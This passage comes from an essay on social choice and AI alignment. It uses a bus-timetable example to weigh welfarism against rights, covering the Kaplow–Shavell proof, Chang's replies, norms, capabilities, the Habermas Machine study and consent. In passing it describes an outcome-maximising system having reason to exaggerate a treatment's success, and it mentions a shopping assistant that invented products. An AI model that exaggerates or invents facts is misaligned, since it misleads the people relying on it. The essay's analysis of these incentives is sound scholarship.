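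One objection is that excluding preferences abandons the idea that made utilitarianism attractive. Chang replies that this depends on what the idea was. If it was that the right principles are those self-interested people would choose without knowing their own desires and abilities, as in Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument, the objection is right. If it was to give everyone equal concern, leaving out contempt for some of them furthers that aim. But the objection succeeds against maximising perceived utility as this proposal defines it, because the hostile passengers really do perceive a better bus service, and a company that subtracts their 0.1 is making a moral judgement about the source of the rating.

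The company would also have to know the source, and it can't tell from a rating of 7.1 why it isn't 7. Some passengers might simply like the faster route. Dworkin noticed the same problem with votes, which mix personal and external preferences. He therefore defended rights as a practical remedy. When we can't remove hostility from the input, rights can still forbid the decisions most likely to result from it.

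### A proof that other values can oppose everyone

The best welfarist reply is that anyone who gives weight to rights, promises or fairness must be prepared to go against what everyone wants. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) give a short proof in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*.

Let F be a score for outcomes that depends on something besides people's utilities. Then there are two outcomes, x and y, where each person has the same utility in both but F(x) is greater than F(y). Let y⁺ be y plus a small amount of some good that everybody wants, such as money. Everybody prefers y⁺ to y, and therefore to x. If F changes only gradually with the amount of that good, a small enough addition leaves F(y⁺) below F(x), so F ranks x above y⁺ even though everybody prefers y⁺.

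For example, suppose the company has promised a morning bus to Cara's village, and can adjust other things so that the three passengers' ratings are 7, 6 and 5 whether it keeps the promise or breaks it. The company scores each outcome by the total of the ratings, plus 2 if it keeps the promise, so keeping it scores 20 and breaking it scores 18. If the company also gave each passenger a refund worth half a point when it broke the promise, the ratings would rise to 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, and the score to 19.5. The company would still keep the promise because 20 is the higher score, even though all three passengers would rather have the refund.

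The ratings already include any feelings the passengers have about broken promises. If Cara resented this one enough, she wouldn't prefer the refund and there would be no conflict. The proof concerns the weight given to a promise beyond its effects on anyone. Kaplow and Shavell use it against many principles, including that punishment should fit the crime and that policy should promote people's capabilities instead of their utilities. Chang reports that they would count every preference in the total, even objectionable ones.

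Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment under the same title, accept the proof for a single society with one set of utility functions but dispute that it establishes welfarism in general. For social choice theorists, welfarism also requires using the same formula for every set of utility functions people might have. Suppose one town adds up its ratings and another multiplies them, because their histories differ. Each town's ranking depends only on its own ratings, but its history determined the formula. Ruling this out requires further assumptions, such as independence.

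Kaplow and Shavell (2004) reply that the point is correct but irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks that punishment should fit the crime wants that principle to affect decisions within a society, and would not be satisfied if each society looked only at utilities and the principle merely influenced which formula it used. This answer is fair, and it also applies to the company's promise.

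Chang's own objection is more fundamental. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000), he shows that the proof needs both continuity and independence, and that dropping either one makes it possible to give weight to fairness without ever opposing a unanimous preference.

Without continuity, the company could use the promise only to break ties. It would keep the promise when the totals were exactly equal, but a refund worth a thousandth of a point would change its decision. This satisfies the Pareto principle but gives the promise almost no influence.

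Chang's more interesting proposal starts from the fairest available outcome and moves away from it only to something that everyone prefers. If all three passengers want the refund, the company breaks the promise. If Cara objects, the company keeps the promise, however much Ann and Ben would gain from the refund. In effect, each passenger has a right to the fair outcome, and the company can depart from it only if all three waive that right.

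Sen's example shows that this rule violates independence, because removing an option that nobody ends up choosing can reverse the order of the other two. If the fairest outcome is the one that best satisfies people's wishes about their own reading, it is "Lewd reads" when all three options are available. Both people prefer "Prude reads" to that, so "Prude reads" ranks first and "nobody reads" ranks last. But if Lewd can't read the language the book is in, "Lewd reads" is not available. The fairest remaining option is "nobody reads", which Prude prefers to "Prude reads", so "nobody reads" now ranks above "Prude reads".

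Kaplow and Shavell called such reversals absurd. Chang thinks they reflect how bargaining works, since Prude agrees to read the book only because Lewd would read it otherwise. His answer is convincing for this case, but the rule creates a bad incentive, since Lewd might spend a year learning the language just to make his threat credible.

The proof therefore doesn't require anyone to ignore rights. To protect them, a designer can sometimes override a unanimous preference, as Sen was willing to do, or make the ranking depend on which options are available. Overriding unanimity sacrifices little in most systems, because passengers almost never all agree. For example, no two of the timetables are ranked the same way by Ann, Ben and Cara.

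### Building rights into a system

Suppose timetable A breaks the promise to Cara's village and timetable B breaks the drivers' right to a rest between shifts, while C respects both. The totals are still 20, 18 and 15. A designer could subtract a penalty for each violation, forbid violations outright, or take such decisions away from the system.

| How the rights enter | All three timetables possible | C becomes impossible |
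|---|---|---|
| Not at all | A | A |
| Penalties: 6 for the promise, 8 for the rest | C | A |
| Hard constraints | C | None |
| Hard constraints, rest takes precedence | C | A |
| Hard constraints, promise takes precedence | C | B |
| System may not decide to breach either right | C | People decide |

With penalties, the system can always reach a decision. When rights conflict, it compares the penalties and accepts whichever violation leaves the higher score. But this means that enough utility can outweigh any right, and a fixed penalty becomes negligible as the population grows. With a thousand times as many passengers of each kind, the totals are 20,000, 18,000 and 15,000, and penalties of 6 and 8 are too small to change the ranking. Kaplow and Shavell's proof also covers penalties that vary gradually.

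Hard constraints work like rights in Robert Nozick's account. People's exercise of their rights fixes some features of the world, and society may choose only among the options that remain. In Sen's example, society has nothing left to choose, because Lewd has decided to read and Prude has decided not to. Nozick's constraints also apply to one's own actions. If denying a rest to one of its own drivers would let the company prevent five other firms from denying rests to theirs, penalties on total violations would favour the denial, but a constraint on the company's conduct would forbid it.

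Constraints can conflict so that together they rule out every option. Manski complains that philosophers often give several broad rights priority over consequences without saying which right comes first. He adds that they tend to classify a policy as just or unjust, with no degrees in between, which makes such conflicts harder to settle. In the table, once C is removed, one order of priority selects A and the other selects B.

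Risk is a further problem, because every bus journey might injure somebody and a constraint that allowed no risk would forbid the whole service. The company could instead allow a one-in-a-million chance of injury per journey, but over a million journeys the chance of at least one injury would be about 63 per cent. Choosing the threshold means weighing safety against transport, which the constraint was supposed to avoid.

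The third approach limits the system's authority. The system might choose freely among timetables that respect both rights but have to pass any other case to the managers, the drivers' union and the village, who would then have to resolve the conflict themselves. The limits of its authority could still be disputed, because a timetable it is allowed to choose can affect matters outside its remit, for instance by making an evening religious service impossible to reach.

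Korinek and Balwit come closest to this view. They treat the social welfare function as an ideal benchmark that no system can reach in practice, and they rely on social norms, laws, markets and technical design to limit the harm a system does to people other than its operator. In one of their examples, a recommendation model maximises engagement, as its operator wants, but makes politics more polarised, so the correction has to come from outside.

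A company could combine the three approaches by forbidding a few serious violations, weighing minor ones against gains in utility, and leaving conflicts between basic rights to people. Whichever approach it chooses, it should decide which rights their holders can waive, and record actual waivers instead of inferring them from high ratings.

### Norms, claims, capabilities and fixed standards

Other proposals replace the objective itself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that developers should align an AI system with the norms of its social role, such as that of an assistant. Everyone with a stake in those norms would negotiate them. Different systems could then serve people with very different aims, as long as each followed standards that benefit everybody and limit harm.

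When people already understand a role, relying on its norms avoids a lot of difficult measurement. A medical assistant shouldn't reveal a patient's records, and we can know this without adding up the utility of the people who want to read them. Norms help the bus company less. A good transport planner publishes accurate timetables and treats villages impartially, but those norms don't settle whether Ann and Ben's gains under A justify Cara's loss. The parties would have to negotiate a norm for such cases, and they might well agree to use the sum of utilities.

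In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reject two popular targets for AI alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither shows how to justify the system's conduct to people with different values. They describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and think systems should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process.

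A fair process of discussion gives Cara's complaint more weight than adding up utilities does, because the company must justify its decision to her without assuming she shares its values. Telling her that the others gained more might not be enough. But people who want a fair process still disagree about who should take part and how to decide when discussion ends without agreement. Arrow's theorem applies if the process ends in a vote, and if it requires unanimity, Cara can block A and Ann can block C.

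The capability approach changes what the company measures. On Amartya Sen's view, a policy should expand what people are able to do and be, whether or not they use those opportunities. Sgarro and Ramachandran apply this to a user who keeps scrolling through a feed. The feed narrows his options to what he has clicked on before, and he can't easily move to another platform because his contacts are all on this one. A high satisfaction score wouldn't show either restriction. They think the approach suits online public spaces best, because people in liberal democracies have a say in how they interact with each other but don't usually decide together what companies sell.

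A bus company could ask whether each passenger can reach a job, a hospital and a shop by bus. That would help the villagers who have stopped hoping for an evening service. But somebody has to choose the list and decide how a hospital compares with a shop. Sen preferred to leave this to public discussion, while Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of central capabilities. Kaplow and Shavell's proof applies here too, because a company that gives weight to capabilities may keep an evening bus that nobody ever uses, even if all three passengers would rather have a slightly lower fare. A defender of the capability approach could answer that the passengers are indifferent because they have gone years without a decent service, but would need evidence for this.

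Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper, want developers to stop treating aggregated preferences as the main target. They propose competence as the objective, subject to constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits a system could adapt to different cultures and to legitimate disagreements about values. They suggest checking each standard against something other than approval:

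- Accuracy, by how well the system's forecasts and stated confidence match events.
- Competence, by results chosen in advance, such as whether a patient recovers.
- Honesty, by whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities.
- Lawfulness, by whether it helps people evade rules that apply predictably to everyone, for example through bribery or fabricated evidence.

They criticise Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for relying on negotiation, since people who tolerate bribery might negotiate a norm that permits it. They also explain why honesty should be a constraint on the objective rather than a term in it. Exaggerating a treatment's chances of success makes patients more likely to take it, so a system that maximises good outcomes has a reason to exaggerate. If dishonesty only lowers the system's score, a large enough benefit will justify the lie. If honesty is a constraint,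 the system can still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, but it can never say something it represents as false.

The law can still conflict with these standards. European law sometimes requires search engines to leave out information about a person, which Kazeev and Phan count as strategic incompleteness. They would omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission, in a general statement if necessary. When a law requires a false assertion, the system can usually refuse to discuss the subject. If silence is illegal too, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

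The proposal assumes that refusing a request satisfies every constraint. That is plausible for a chatbot asked to write a fake testimonial, but a bus company that refuses to run any timetable breaks its promise to the village, and a benefits office that refuses to decide leaves people without money. The standards are also less fixed than they seem. Kazeev and Phan accept that how strictly a system enforces honesty has to depend on what customers will tolerate, because people would discard an assistant that lectured them for requesting a sales pitch. A system that states a falsehood it believes would also pass the honesty test, so they need accuracy as a separate standard.

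Their standards would still have prevented some of the failures in the previous section, such as the shopping assistant that invented 8K televisions. But they don't provide a way to choose between A, B and C, because what counts as competence depends on the user's goal, and Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals open to legitimate disagreement. The company's problem is that its passengers have different goals.

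### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation might help here because people can change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate agreement comes from free and equal discussion.

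Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote down an opinion. The machine drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common, and the members rated and ranked them. They then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine used these to produce revised versions, which the group judged again.

In one experiment, one member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as a human mediator and wrote statements from the same material as the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. In further tests with more than 1,500 people, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the machine's mediation. This is roughly equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided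 question.

The researchers repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine topics, including Brexit and universal childcare. The results were similar. This suggests that the findings don't depend on the usual volunteers from online panels, although the evidence comes from the team that built the machine.

A preference of 56 per cent is a modest win over people who weren't professional mediators, and it concerns wording. A group may like a statement because it resolves a disagreement or because it is vague enough for everyone to accept, and the ratings alone don't show which. The movement in people's opinions is better evidence of persuasion, but opinions can converge without becoming more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it.

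The machine also has to combine preferences. One language model writes the candidate statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method. If one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, it wins. If the majorities among three statements form a cycle, the method in effect disregards the narrowest one. Adding a paraphrase of a statement doesn't change which of the others wins, provided everyone ranks the two versions next to each other. The method therefore avoids the problem that near-duplicates cause for Borda scores.

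But the rule uses only rankings, so in the kindergarten example it would choose the toys, because four children out of five prefer them. An earlier system, which Bakker and colleagues described in 2022, predicted how strongly each person would agree with a statement and combined the predictions with explicit welfare functions, including a sum and more egalitarian formulas. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, which suggests that the statements reflected what people had written and weren't just agreeable prose.

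The round of criticism gives a minority a second chance to influence the text. Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording and found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while still respecting the majority. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, was concerned that some minorities may be too small to influence a statement that affects them more than anyone else, and that participants cannot explain their feelings and so develop empathy for one another. Her second concern weakens the link with Habermas, because participants exchange reasons with a machine and never talk to each other.

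Andrew Konya and colleagues used similar methods outside the laboratory in 2024, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Their process used language models and favoured statements with support on both sides. It produced joint statements that at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side supported. That level of agreement is impressive given the circumstances, but peacebuilders are among the people most willing to look for agreement. The study also did not test the Habermas Machine itself.

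A mediator could help the bus company find a fourth timetable that nobody had considered, or show Ann and Ben why the early bus matters so much in Cara's village. But it would be risky to treat the winning statement as the passengers' decision, because the company would still have to ask whether the passengers meant to authorise anything when they approved the text.

### Consent and the authority to decide

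Two bus companies in different towns might both run timetable B, one because it calculated that B had the highest total rating, and the other because it proposed B to its passengers and they all accepted. If the ratings are the same in both towns, a welfarist must say that the outcomes are equally good. But a passenger in the first town can ask who gave the company the right to decide, and the correctness of the calculation doesn't seem to answer that question.

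A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she knows for certain that the operation would benefit the patient. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), describes the general mistake as inferring from someone's expertise that they are entitled to be the boss.

Joseph Raz gave expertise more weight. He held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would, and if deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. An accurate system that coordinates traffic lights could meet both conditions without anyone's consent. A system that chose what Prude reads would fail the second, however well it predicted his enjoyment. Setting a timetable is closer to coordinating traffic lights, although people who arrange their working lives around the timetable might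 disagree.

Utilitarians can explain much of this without giving consent any value of its own. People usually know things about their lives that a planner doesn't, they resent being overruled, and a planner who has to ask will make fewer mistakes. A planner who counted all these effects would normally ask. Utilitarianism and the view that consent matters in itself lead to different conclusions only when the planner has counted everything and acts in secret. If the surgeon operates on the unwilling patient without anyone ever finding out, and the patient lives happily for years, most people still think she wronged him. Someone who doesn't share that judgement has little reason to accept that consent matters in itself.

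The planner rarely has such certainty in real decisions. When Cara disputes the company's estimate, the rule that "the correct calculation decides" can't settle who is right. The company needs a way to reach a decision that people can accept while they still disagree, and it would need one even if authority ultimately depended on good results.

Consent has serious problems of its own. The first is that people almost never all agree, so political philosophers have looked for substitutes. Some say that people consent tacitly by staying in a country, but David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping overboard. Clicking "I agree" on the only bus app in the county is not much better as consent, because riders have no other app to choose. Others appeal to what people would accept under ideal conditions, as Rawls did with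 the veil of ignorance. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. It may show that a principle is fair, but it doesn't bind people through an agreement they never made.

Predicted consent has the same weakness. Suppose a system is 95 per cent sure that Prude would accept the trade with Lewd. Prude's consent is an act that changes what others may do to him, and until he gives it the system has only a forecast. He might refuse for a reason that isn't in the data, or for none. But asking everyone about every minor adjustment would be impractical, so it makes sense to rely on forecasts for small, reversible choices and ask first about large or permanent ones.

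A workable compromise is for people to consent to a procedure. The passengers could agree to let the system choose the option with the highest total for a year, with guaranteed minimum service, a right to appeal and a vote on whether to continue. If Cara has agreed to this and the system then picks A, the company can justify the decision to her by her agreement as well as by the total. She might well agree if she expected to win as often as she lost. The justification is much weaker if her village loses every time, or if Ann and Ben outvoted her on the procedure. It also doesn't extend to people nobody asked. In the benefits study, non-claimants misjudged what claimants wanted, and they couldn't consent on claimants' behalf.

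Consent also doesn't make a decision wise. Ann and Cara both favoured applying for timetable A because they held opposite beliefs about the regulator. Their agreement could have given the company permission to apply without making the application worth making.
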